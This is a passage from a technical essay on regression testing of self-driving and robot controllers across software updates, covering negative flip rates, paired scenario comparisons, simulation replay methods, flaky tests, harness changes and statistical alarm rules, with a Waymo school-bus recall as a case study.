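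Updates that brought no improvement also produced flips. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same data and got almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate was 6.44%. Training involves random choices, so each run ends with errors on somewhat different images. A team that retrains a network should therefore expect some new failures even if it meant to change nothing.

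Raw negative flip rates are hard to compare between updates, because a model that makes more errors has more chances to make new ones. Yan and colleagues therefore divided the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy multiplied by the new model's error rate. This relative rate is 27% for the change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. The invented controller has a much lower flip rate, 1.2%, but a higher relative rate of about 42%, which is 1.2% divided by 0.96 × 0.03.

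Reducing the average error can conflict with reducing new failures. Yan and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 to imitate the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old network had labelled correctly. In one variant, the negative flip rate fell from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%. A team choosing between these two networks by error rate alone would pick the one with more new failures.

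Language classifiers show the same pattern. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a language model with a larger version to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but the answers for 2.82% of question pairs changed from right to wrong (the negative flip rate), about eight times the gain in accuracy.

More recent work also looks for losses that the original test set does not contain. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, present a tool that compares successive versions of a language classifier with the help of metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, inserting extra spaces into a sentence should not alter its label. The tool works in four steps:

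1. It applies the changes to labelled sentences and stores the original and altered versions as a fixed test set.
2. It runs both versions of the classifier on all of them.
3. It keeps only the sentences whose original form both versions label correctly.
4. On those, it calculates how often each version obeys the rule, and flags the update if that rate has fallen by more than a set threshold.

In one retraining step, accuracy on the original sentences rose from 46.5% to 72.6%. But among the 7,513 sentences that both versions labelled correctly, the share that kept the same label after spaces were inserted fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. New failures therefore outnumbered fixes by about 1,800, which is the minimum number of new failures. Hossain and colleagues made 81 comparisons of this kind over three successive updates and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of which were grounds for blocking the release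 under the tool's rules.

In the third step, the tool keeps only sentences that both versions label correctly, so it discards every ordinary negative flip on the original sentences. It therefore tests only whether the new version has become more fragile where both versions look sound. A team would also need to check for those flips.

Yan and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues tested classifiers, not controllers. A classifier gives one label to a fixed input, and that label, unlike a controller's action, does not affect the next input. The formula still applies to controllers because it only involves counting, but the measured flip rates do not carry over. A 5% rate for an image classifier is no reason to expect a driving update to break 5% of its scenarios.

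### How many successes a robot loses

For robots, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, published paired counts for a system that they improved in stages. The robot has to drive around a simulated kitchen and complete household tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks, such as reheating a waffle. A language model plans the work and sends short instructions to a vision-language-action policy, which moves the robot. The researchers left that policy unchanged and added four aids around it. These were guidance from recorded demonstrations, a memory of earlier camera images, a correction to where the robot parks its base, and a correction to the position of its gripper. They ran every configuration on the same 100 episodes, each with the same initial state:

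| Change | Successes out of 100 | Fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add demonstrations | 19 → 25 | 8 | 2 |
| Add visual memory | 25 → 29 | 7 | 3 |
| Add base correction | 29 → 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Add gripper correction | 40 → 47 | 10 | 3 |
| First configuration to last | 19 → 47 | 30 | 2 |

Each addition raised the success rate but also introduced new failures. The four additions introduced 12 in total, but comparing the first configuration directly with the last shows only 2. The other 10 were either fixed by a later addition or were episodes that one addition had fixed and a later one broke again. On 100 episodes not used in development, the full system fixed 33 failures and introduced 2.

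An update can cause new failures only in scenarios where the old version succeeded. In the first configuration, two new failures seem few next to 30 fixes, but the old version had only 19 successes, so the update broke 10.5% of them. If an update broke the same share of successes for a controller that passes 96% of its scenarios, about 100 scenarios in 1,000 would newly fail. Fixes could not make up for that, because only 40 of the 1,000 were failing before.

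The counts are small, and each configuration had only one run per episode, so some of the changed results may be run-to-run variation. The aids also differ from a retrained policy, whose weights may all change at once. The study shows that new failures appeared even when engineers added aids for specific known weaknesses, but it can't indicate how many to expect from retraining.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows a proportionally larger loss. A general-purpose AI agent first controlled a simulated robot directly, and then could hand parts of the work to a trained policy. Successes rose from 237 to 269 out of 510 episodes with one policy and to 284 with another. But 59 episodes that had succeeded under direct control failed with the first policy, and 49 failed with the second. These are about a quarter and a fifth of the earlier successes, while *DriveAnchor*'s 754 new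 failures are 8% of the cases its planner had passed before.

A small change in the average does not show that a policy is stable either. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests the same robot policy with and without a change in the surroundings partway through the task. This compares conditions rather than versions, but the arithmetic is the same. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in average success, but it had succeeded in only 26.1% of cases without the change, and it failed in 56.1% of those cases when the surroundings changed. MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 successes and gained 264. Its success rate fell by 13.4 points, but it lost 20.8% of its original successes. A report on an update should therefore give new failures as a share of the old version's passes as well as of all scenarios.

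### Waymo's figure for pedestrian injuries

Public statements about safety usually rely on aggregates too. On 5 December 2025, Waymo announced that it would recall its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In the same statement, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's record showed "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

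The injury-crash figure is consistent with the school bus fault. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, and Waymo knew of no collisions related to the recalled behaviour. Encounters with stopped buses are also a small part of all driving, so even a few injuries there might barely change the total. Most importantly, the comparison is with human drivers, not with Waymo's previous release, so the cars could be much safer than people on average both before and after an update that made them worse around school buses.

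After citing the figure, Peña acknowledged the problem. He said that high safety standards meant recognising when the cars should behave better, and gave this as the reason for the recall. Waymo disclosed less about the situation itself. Axios reported that the company believed its November software had made the cars better than human drivers in such encounters. That claim addresses the relevant category, but the report contains no rate to support it. The Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the issue. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined.

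The local news outlet KXAN obtained video of another Austin incident, which happened on 19 December. By then, school-bus cameras there had recorded at least 22 cases during the school year, seven with children visible, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. A Waymo spokesperson repeated the twelvefold pedestrian comparison and said that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update. The improvement may well have been real, but a comparison of injury crashes across all driving is not evidence of it.

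## Running both versions on the same scenario

A paired comparison requires both versions to face the same scenario, but two controllers that act differently soon end up in different situations. Developers must therefore decide what to hold fixed. A poor choice can produce new failures that would never happen on the road, or hide real ones.

Suppose a team has recorded a drive in which the old version approaches a pedestrian crossing at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The old version brakes for a pedestrian, and the driver behind brakes just as hard one second later. The car behind covers 15 metres in that second, so it stops with 5 metres to spare. The new version brakes equally hard but starts half a second earlier, so it stops 7.5 metres before the point where the old version stopped.

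### Three ways to hold a scenario fixed

In open-loop replay, both versions receive the same recorded inputs, here camera images, at the same moments. The tester sees that the new version commands braking half a second sooner. After that, the images no longer match the new version's actions. They still show the car approaching the crossing at full speed, and the new version may command more braking when its first command has no visible effect. It would never have been in that situation on the road, so the tester can learn little from its later commands. Replay also can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time, because no car moves.

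A simulator can instead let the tested car move as its controller commands while everyone else repeats their recorded paths, so the run is closed-loop only for the tested car. The car behind now stops where it did in the recording, 2.5 metres past the new version's rear bumper. The simulator reports a collision and the team records a new failure, although a real driver would have seen the brake lights. The old version passes because the other driver was responding to it when the recording was made. Such errors therefore tend to make the new version look worse than it is. Ignoring all collisions from behind would be a poor remedy, since needless braking, as in Tesla's 2021 recall, can cause such crashes.

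Fixed paths can also hide a new failure. Suppose a van in the recording slowed down because the old version signalled before merging. If the new version merges without signalling, the simulated van still slows down, so the merge looks safe.

The remaining option is to give both versions the same starting state and let the other agents react by the same rules. If the rule is that a driver brakes one second after the car in front, the car behind stops 5 metres short of either version, and there is no new failure. But this verdict depends on the rule. For a reaction time of t seconds, the final gap in metres is

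20 − 15t

so any reaction slower than about 1.3 seconds ends in a crash. The driver in the recording may have reacted quickly because he had seen the pedestrian himself. If the new version brakes before he can see anybody, he may need 1.5 seconds and hit it. A tester can deal with this by running both versions with a range of reaction times and noting where the verdicts change.

Reactive agents can also make the two runs diverge. A car that brakes earlier may miss a green light and never meet the cyclist it was supposed to be tested on. Triggering the event by the car's position helps. For example, the cyclist can set off when the car is 30 metres away instead of 40 seconds into the run. Both versions then meet the cyclist, though perhaps at different speeds. The tester should still check that the event took place, because a run without the cyclist doesn't test how the car responds to one.

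Reactive agents are usually the best choice for judging a whole vehicle. Replay takes much less computing and works well for testing a single perception module or finding when two versions begin to diverge. Fixed paths are acceptable as long as the tested car stays close to where the old version drove. A team can measure how far the car is from the old version's path and move the scenario to reactive simulation once that distance exceeds a limit. In the example, the 7.5-metre shift is already larger than the 5-metre gap between the cars.

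### Replay in practice

In a modular driving system, each module publishes its results to a named channel, and a recording stores the messages from every channel. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes how developers use these recordings to test one updated module at a time. They feed it the recorded messages it would normally receive, then compare its output with what the old module published. The researchers worked with Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

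The channels don't line up because Apollo's localisation module publishes every 0.1 seconds and its prediction module every 0.15. The researchers used the busiest channel as the time reference and filled gaps in the others with the most recent message. They also removed repetitive driving, such as ten minutes in one motorway lane. This shortened the recordings by over 34%, and the shorter versions still revealed 99% of the planted faults that the full recordings did. But planted faults may be easier to find than the side effects of a real update.

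Testing one channel at a time would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, in which a new prediction method triggered older features downstream. If a test had fed those features the old predictions from a recording, their behavior would not have changed. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing such faults by replaying the recording through the updated module and everything that depends on it.

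The company comma uses replay to test openpilot. *Process replay*, part of its documentation, describes a test that runs automatically on every code change. The test takes a segment of a logged drive for each make of car, runs it through individual processes, and compares the output with a known good replay. If the output differs, the developer has to check whether the change was intentional, and if it was, comma updates the reference. The documentation lists nine processes, including those for radar, planning and localisation, though the list may be out of date.

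An exact comparison needs processes that always give the same output for the same input, so comma's engineers had to stop theirs from relying on the system clock. The test is ideal for refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does, because there should be no differences. Updates meant to change behaviour are harder to check this way, because a developer may have to approve many differences at once, and any new failure among them becomes part of the reference.

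comma no longer checks its trained driving model against stored outputs. That check rarely failed, did not cover driving behaviour, and needed a manual update with every new model, so comma replaced it with two tests. One posts plots of the old and new outputs for a developer to review, and the other is a closed-loop drive along a set track in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

For *openpilot 0.11*, comma also compared the new model with earlier ones on an empty simulated highway. It started each model at the same set of initial speeds and let its speed settle. According to comma, the new model was much more confident at choosing an appropriate speed. Open-loop replay couldn't have tested this, because the speed in a recording doesn't respond to the model. Using an empty road avoids having to simulate how other drivers react, but the test can't reveal failures that involve other traffic.

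comma trained the new model in a learned simulator, a neural network that generates the video the model sees. It had trained the earlier models in a hand-coded simulator, which could reproduce only small changes of speed and, comma found, had flaws that models learned to exploit. comma did not specify where it ran the speed comparison. If it used the learned simulator, the new model may have had an advantage simply from having trained there.

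Replay is not always possible either. If the new version uses additional cameras, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super does, old recordings don't contain the views it needs.

### Matched random seeds

Simulators use random numbers to produce sensor noise, pedestrian movements, and other variation. The computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If both versions run with the same seed, they should encounter the same noise and the same pedestrians.

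Let A be the smallest distance to a pedestrian in a run of the old version, and B the same distance for the new version. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two results rise and fall together. With unrelated seeds it is zero, and the two variances add. With matched seeds, a pedestrian who steps out early shortens both distances, so the covariance is positive and part of the variation cancels in the difference between them.

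Suppose each distance has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so its variance is 0.25. Without matching, the difference between two distances has a variance of 0.5. If matching gives a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.2 and the variance of the difference drops to 0.1. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 5 centimetres then takes 40 pairs of runs instead of 200.

The benefit disappears if the two runs stop using the same random numbers for the same events. For example, the new version might brake earlier, causing the simulator to draw one extra number for a waiting pedestrian. Every later random event in that run would then use a different number from the one in the old version's run. Giving each pedestrian and sensor its own sequence of random numbers largely prevents this.

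Some simulators can produce different runs from the same random seed. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that pedestrians in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, move completely at random even when the seed is fixed. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. Two runs with identical settings could therefore begin with different traffic without the tester knowing. Logging the starting state of each run would at least reveal these differences.

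### How much does one version vary?

Setting the random seed doesn't control the timing of a simulation's computations. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 runs of one driving simulation with identical settings. Both of its measures varied between runs, even without added sensor noise. The simulation's programs ran asynchronously, so small changes in computing time affected the results. The paper also traces the variation to the solver that calculated the car's movements, which was not deterministic.

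Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied two systems with different sources of variation. One was a lift dispatcher that used a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers, tested in a deterministic simulator. The other was a small wheeled robot, whose runs differed mainly because of the simulator's physics, message delays, and fluctuations in its neural network's response time. A team trying to make its tests more repeatable should keep the dispatcher's randomness, because it is part of the product, but remove as much of the variation caused by errors in simulated physics as it can. Message delays are harder to classify, because a real robot has them too, though perhaps not of the same size.

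Engineers call a test flaky if the same version sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Several groups have measured how common this is in driving simulators, with very different results:

- Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined five test setups. As Valle and colleagues summarise the findings, between 4% and 68% of the generated tests were unstable by one measure, and by a stricter one up to 74% were in some setups.
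- Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of the benchmark scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. They found none in MetaDrive.
- In a later study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same three researchers did find flaky scenarios in MetaDrive, but only 3 out of 1,000.

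This doesn't give a general figure, so a team has to measure its own setup. The simulator also affects which failures appear. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in most cases, a failure found in one simulator could not be reproduced in another. Both versions therefore have to run in the same simulator, and a new failure is more convincing if it also appears in a second simulator.

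### Comparing the old version with itself

If both versions fail 10% of the time, chance alone produces about 9 apparent new failures in 100 scenarios, and anything from about 4 to 14 would be unremarkable.

A real team doesn't know its failure probabilities, but it can measure run-to-run variation directly. It runs the old version twice on the whole suite, under the same conditions as the planned comparison, and fills in the paired table as if the second set of results came from an update. Every apparent new failure in this table is due to run-to-run variation. If the old version shows 9 new failures against itself, then 11 for the new version is no sign of a problem, but 30 clearly is.

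Comparing repeated runs of the new version on the same scenario is also useful, because an update may cause a scenario that always passed to fail half the time. The old version's results can't show that the new one has become less predictable.

The check gives a total for the suite but doesn't identify which of the 11 failures the update caused, so the team has to repeat the suspicious scenarios. Suppose it runs each one 20 more times with each version. A scenario with an unchanged 10% failure rate should fail about twice under either version, while one that the update has broken completely will fail all 20 times under the new version. The team should count only these repeat runs, because it picked the scenarios for having failed under the new version, and including the original runs would bias the result.

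Repeating only the suspicious scenarios still misses many new failures. If an update raises the chance of failure in a scenario from zero to 10%, a single run of the new version has a 90% chance of passing, and if it passes, testers won't repeat the scenario. The most serious scenarios therefore deserve repeated runs regardless of the first result.

Repeated runs of both versions soon add up to a lot of simulator time. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, running two versions ten times each on 1,000 scenarios would take one simulator about 180 days. Teams can shorten this by using many machines at once and by using sequential tests, which let them stop once the evidence is clear enough.

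Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to trigger the failure, and found that the shortened tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals, because less could vary by chance before the failure. Before relying on a shortened scenario, a tester should confirm that it still leads to the same failure, since a removed event may have been part of the cause.

### Fair comparisons on a physical robot

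A physical test has no random seed to fix, so somebody has to put the objects back after every run. If a glass starts two centimetres further to the left, the table-clearing arm may fail for that reason alone. A practical method is to photograph the starting arrangement and overlay the photograph on the live camera image, so that the person resetting the table can move each object until it matches. The robot's own starting position has to be reset just as carefully. Some objects, such as a crumpled napkin, can't be reset exactly, so the team has to rely on repeated runs.

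Conditions also drift during a day of testing. Motors warm up, gripper pads wear smooth and the daylight changes. Suppose this drift lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point per run. If the team runs the old version 20 times and then the new version 20 times, the new one will come out 10 points worse even if the two are equally good. Alternating the versions reduces that error to half a point. Repeating the order old, new, new, old removes it if the drift is steady. Randomizing the order within each pair is a good alternative because it also protects against unexpected patterns.

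People can bias the result without meaning to. An evaluator who hopes the update has worked may place a glass a little more conveniently for it, wait longer before stopping a run that is going badly, or count a clumsy placement as a success. To prevent this, a script can select the version for each run and hide its name until all the scores are in. Evaluators may still recognize some updates, for example if the new version moves noticeably faster. In that case, the person who resets the objects should do so before the script selects a version, and somebody else can score the runs from video, using criteria the team wrote down before the first run.

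Doing all runs of a scenario close together in time keeps lighting and objects similar, but a fault that appears only when the motors are cold will affect just the first scenarios of the day. Spreading some repeats across several days makes such faults easier to notice.

### When the test harness changes

Running only the new version and comparing it with stored results from the old one is risky if anyone has changed the test harness since those results were recorded. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a harness can alter results even when the system under test is unchanged.

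Huo and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 tests of physical understanding. In each test the model processes two videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The test harness uses the model's prediction errors to give each video a plausibility score, and the test counts as correct if the possible video scores higher. They ran every test at four settings, which varied how much of the video the model could use, and labelled each test by the number of settings at which it was correct. They call this method TetraState.

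The harness mistakenly included zero-valued padding entries when it averaged the prediction errors. Fixing this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, a change most teams would ignore. But the fix changed the labels of 11 of the 506 tests, of which 6 improved and 5 got worse. Eight of the 11 switched between correct at every setting and wrong at every setting.

In another revision, the researchers deliberately changed which predictions entered the score. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points to 51.1%, although 114 tests got worse and only 100 got better. The number of tests the model got right at a majority of the four settings fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy still rose because it excluded tests the model got right at exactly two settings. There were more of these after the revision, so the number of tests counted fell from 470 to 442.

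Comparing the old version with itself would not have exposed either problem, because these runs were deterministic. Repeating them under the same harness gives identical results, including the same errors.

The study tested video models, which don't control anything, and both revisions affected the same model. Huo and colleagues examined the revisions after the fact and defined their measure of regression after seeing the results. The figures therefore show that a harness change can look like an update that fixes some failures and introduces others, but not how often this happens in robotics.

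A team that has to change its harness and controller together can separate the two effects by running the old controller under both harnesses and the new controller under the new harness. Apart from run-to-run variation, any difference between the old controller's two sets of results comes from the harness, and any difference between the controllers under the new harness comes from the update. The team also needs to know which harness produced each stored result. Huo and colleagues give each variant of their harness its own version identifier, and their software will not combine results with different identifiers.

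## Measuring how differently two versions behave

If both versions pass a scenario, a pass/fail table shows no difference between them, however differently they behaved. Both versions pass most scenarios, including 948 of the 1,000 in the invented driving example. Measuring the behaviour itself can show differences in these runs too, including whether an update has reduced a safety margin before it causes any failure.

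### Passing with less to spare

Suppose a car has to stop for a pedestrian, and a run fails only if the car hits her. The old version stops 3 metres short of her on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The new version stops 2 metres short on average, with the same standard deviation. If the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of hitting her rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 44.

A team that runs each version 20 times will probably see no collision, since the new version has a 63% chance of passing all 20 runs. But the stopping distances from the same runs reveal the change, because the two averages should differ by about a metre and the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 metres.

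A pass/fail test can also be loose enough to pass poor driving. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), entrants wrote software that generated virtual roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. The organisers' test infrastructure recorded a failure once the part of the car outside the lane passed a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5, at least half the car had to be outside. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, a version that strays 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane passes at that setting, and so does one that strays 1.4 metres, with nearly a third of the car over the line. The rule suits a contest to find obvious failures, but it is too coarse for comparing versions. Jiang and colleagues list the detection of minor violations as one of the things that distinguish autonomous systems from ordinary software, because even a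 very small driving error can have severe consequences.

The tester needs to know the spread of a safety margin as well as its average, because a version with a smaller average margin can be safer if the margin varies less. A car that stops 1 metre short on average, give or take 20 centimetres, is less likely to hit anybody than one that stops 3 metres short, give or take a metre.

### Differences in commands

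The most detailed comparison looks at what each version commands at each moment. If u(t) is the steering angle that a version commands at time t, the difference is

d(t) = u_new(t) − u_old(t)

This works best in open-loop replay. In closed-loop runs, the commands are comparable only until the two runs diverge.

Testers need to calculate differences in steering and braking separately, because adding degrees to metres per second squared gives a meaningless number. For a robot arm, comparing the gripper's intended position is often more useful than comparing joint angles, since many arms can reach the same position with their joints bent in different ways. Some learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so a tester has to collect several commands from each version for the same image and compare the two sets.

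A delay in braking can look like a difference in braking force. Suppose both versions increase their braking from zero to 6 m/s² over half a second, but the new one starts 0.1 seconds later. Their commands differ by 1.2 m/s² for most of the build-up, although both reach the same peak. Shifting the new version's commands 0.1 seconds earlier removes the difference, and the tester can then report the delay separately. The delay matters because a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres in that time.

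### Differences between runs

A large difference in commands may have little effect on the run as a whole, so a team also needs measures that summarise each run. These are common choices for driving and manipulation:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The gap to another road user divided by the closing speed, at its lowest point | Two cars 30 cm apart at equal speed have no time to collision |
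| Peak braking | The hardest deceleration | Hard braking is correct if a child runs out |
| Greatest lane offset | The furthest the car's centre gets from the lane's centre | Giving a cyclist room looks the same as drifting |
| Peak contact force | The highest reading from a force sensor in the wrist or gripper | A gripper that never touches the glass gets the best value |
| Repeated grasps | How often the gripper has to try an object again | A robot that gives up after one attempt looks good |
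| Time taken | The time from the start to the end of the task | A run that fails early is short |
| Progress | The share of the task's stages completed | Some stages are much harder than others |

The team calculates a measure such as time to collision for both versions in each scenario. A car 12 metres behind another and 4 m/s faster, for example, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The team then subtracts the old version's value from the new version's. Unlike a difference in commands, the result usually shows whether the new version did better or worse.

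Reading several measures together helps explain a change in behavior. If the table-clearing arm now applies a higher peak force and needs fewer repeated grasps, it is probably gripping more firmly. A firmer grip is useful for picking up a mug but could break a wine glass.

Measuring progress is particularly useful for difficult tasks, where nearly every run fails and pass/fail results barely distinguish the two versions. If the old version clears four of five objects before it fails and the new version clears only one, a pass/fail table lists an inherited failure because both versions failed. Measuring progress also shows that the new version cleared three fewer objects.

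These measures use only the controller's external behavior, so they don't depend on how it works inside. *DriveFuzz*, a tool that generates driving tests to uncover bugs, monitors the state of the vehicle instead of examining each layer of the software, so it can detect a bug in any layer. A team can also use run summaries to compare a modular old version with an end-to-end new one, even if the two have no internal signals in common.

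### Differences between distributions

Averaging a run summary over the whole suite brings back the problem of the aggregate metric. Here are invented minimum times to collision for two versions, each run once on the same 100 scenarios:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 50 runs at 3.5 s, 50 at 4.5 s | 10 runs at 1.3 s, 90 at 4.3 s |
| Mean | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Median | 4.0 s | 4.3 s |
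| Mean of the 10 lowest | 3.5 s | 1.3 s |

The two versions have equal means, and the new version has a better median. Neither version crashed, so a test oracle that rejects only collisions passes all 200 runs. But the new version came within 1.3 seconds of a collision in ten scenarios, while the old version never came closer than 3.5 seconds.

A general-purpose statistical test can detect that the distributions differ but highlight the wrong part of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, finds the value where the two versions differ most in their share of results at or below it. Here that value is just above 4.3 seconds, where the shares are 100% for the new version and 50% for the old. This 50-point gap comes from harmless runs, while the ten dangerous runs produce a gap of only 10 points. A tester who cares about near-collisions should therefore compare the low end directly,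 for example with the mean of the lowest tenth, though with 100 runs this mean is based on only ten of them.

Distributions also don't show which scenario produced which value. Suppose an update lowered the time to collision from 4.5 to 3.5 seconds in half of the scenarios and raised it from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds in the other half. The old and new distributions would be identical, even if the first half all involved pedestrians and the second half parked vans. To see that the time to collision had fallen in the pedestrian scenarios, the team would have to compare the two versions scenario by scenario.

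### DiffTest4AV

Measuring differences is fairly easy. Deciding which of them deserve attention is harder, especially when the inputs come with no correct answers. Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, address this problem for driving. Public datasets of road images offer a great variety of inputs, which could help testers reach rare situations sooner, but they contain no oracle for how a car should drive. The researchers' framework, DiffTest4AV, looks for disagreement between versions instead. Its design responds to three difficulties:

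1. Many outputs may be acceptable for the same image. The framework uses statistical analysis to pick out the differences that are meaningful.
2. The supply of rare inputs is far too large to explore fully. The framework judges how important each difference is by its severity.
3. A driving controller runs in a continuous loop, so an error has to persist before it affects the car. The framework uses sequential analysis, which examines outputs in order as they arrive, to find errors that last.

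Woodlief and colleagues tried the framework on five versions of openpilot with three image datasets. They report that it can detect test failures that are severe, long-lasting and statistically well supported. People drive with openpilot on public roads, so the results are evidence that this kind of comparison can find serious disagreements in released software. They are much weaker evidence about crashes, because the test is open-loop. The framework's software received the conference's badges for being available and functional, so other teams can try it on their own controllers.

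With five versions instead of two, a tester can also see whether one behaves differently from the other four. Agreement among the four would be only weak evidence that the fifth is wrong, because the versions are so closely related.

A team with more alarms than it can review needs to rank them by probability as well as severity, because a severe difference in a situation that almost never arises may be less urgent than a moderate one that occurs every day. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), an earlier independent evaluation of openpilot, also requires a test framework to rank failures and to compare them with previous performance quickly enough to keep up with development. It ranked failures by probability, using a learned model.

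### Why persistence matters

A steering example shows how much the duration of a difference matters. Suppose a car travels at speed v and has a wheelbase L, the distance between its front and rear axles. If the new version turns the road wheels by an extra angle δ, a simple approximation for the extra sideways movement after t seconds is

y(t) ≈ ½ × (v² tan δ / L) × t²

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), an extra half degree of steering moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase about 0.6 centimetres sideways in 0.1 seconds and about 0.65 metres in one second. If the difference lasts ten times as long, the shift is a hundred times as large. A centred car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so a second of extra steering uses up most of that space. The formula ignores sideways tyre slip and steering delay, so a real car would usually move somewhat less.

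Direction matters as much as duration. If the half degree switched between left and right every 0.05 seconds, the average size of the difference would be the same, but the car would move only about 3 centimetres sideways in a second. A tester who averages the absolute differences over a recording can't tell this harmless switching from a steady pull towards the next lane.

The sideways shift given by the same formula is a sensible measure of how severe a difference is. A half-degree difference in steering angle shifts the car 65 centimetres in one second at 20 m/s but only 4 centimetres at 5 m/s, because the shift grows with the square of the speed. Ranking differences by angle would treat these two cases as equally severe.

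Planning failures also often emerge over several frames, which makes it hard to isolate the scene or task responsible, according to *SafePlanner* (2026). The paper describes a method for finding hazardous behaviour in the planning module of Baidu's Apollo.

Some brief differences are still dangerous. A gripper that opens for a tenth of a second drops the glass it is holding, and a short false warning may trigger emergency braking that continues after the warning ends. A team should therefore flag differences in commands whose effects accumulate, such as steering, only if they persist, but flag even a single wrong command if its effect is hard to undo.

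### Turning differences into alarms

An invented example shows how the three steps can work together. Its rules and numbers are illustrative and do not come from DiffTest4AV.

A team plays an hour of ordinary driving, at 20 images per second, to both versions. The steering differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The team flags any difference of more than 0.3 degrees in either direction. If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.27% of the 72,000 differences will exceed that limit, so the team will get about 190 flags from an hour of driving with nothing wrong.

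The team then calculates how far sideways each flagged difference would move the vehicle if it lasted a second, and drops those that would move it less than 20 centimetres. For example, they drop a 0.3-degree difference at 5 m/s in a car park, where the shift would be about 2 centimetres, but keep the same difference at 20 m/s, where it would be 39 centimetres.

For persistence, the team could require ten flagged images in a row, all in the same direction. That would remove nearly all the chance flags, but it would also miss a steady difference of 0.25 degrees, which never reaches the limit and would still move the car 32 centimetres in a second. A cumulative sum, a standard tool of sequential analysis, handles this better. After each image the team updates a running total:

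S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − 0.2)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 1. A single difference of 0.5 degrees raises S to 0.3, and if the following differences are zero, S returns to zero two images later. A steady difference of 0.5 degrees adds 0.3 per image and raises an alarm on the fourth image. A steady difference of 0.25 degrees adds only 0.05 per image but still raises an alarm on the 21st image, after about a second. A second total, with the sign of d reversed, covers differences in the other direction.

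These calculations underestimate the false-alarm rate because they treat images as independent. Two images taken 0.05 seconds apart are almost the same, so a shadow that causes an error in one version now will probably still cause it in the next image. The team therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate. Comparing the old version with itself won't help if its network is deterministic, because the outputs will be identical. Most false alarms will be real differences between two acceptable actions, such as passing a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare or with 2, so people have to review a random sample of the alarms to find out how many are harmless. If 40 of 50 are, the team can raise its limits, but it will then miss some smaller faults.

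The persistence requirement should be in seconds, because datasets record images at different rates. A table on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of scientific software, lists 20 images per second for comma2k19, a collection of motorway drives, and 12 for nuScenes, a collection of city drives. The aligned version of nuScenes has only 2. Ten images in a row span half a second in comma2k19 but five seconds in the aligned version of nuScenes, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 100 metres.

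### What agreement and disagreement leave open

If both versions make the same error, the difference between them is zero and the comparison misses it. Suppose both were trained on data from cars with a slightly misaligned position sensor, and both now drive 40 centimetres too far to the right. If the new version drifts another 10 centimetres to the right, the comparison shows a difference of only 10 centimetres, although the car is 50 centimetres off centre. Better statistics can't fix this, because the difference doesn't include the shared error. The team also has to save the absolute values and check them against something outside both versions, such as the lane markings or a fixed minimum distance to pedestrians.

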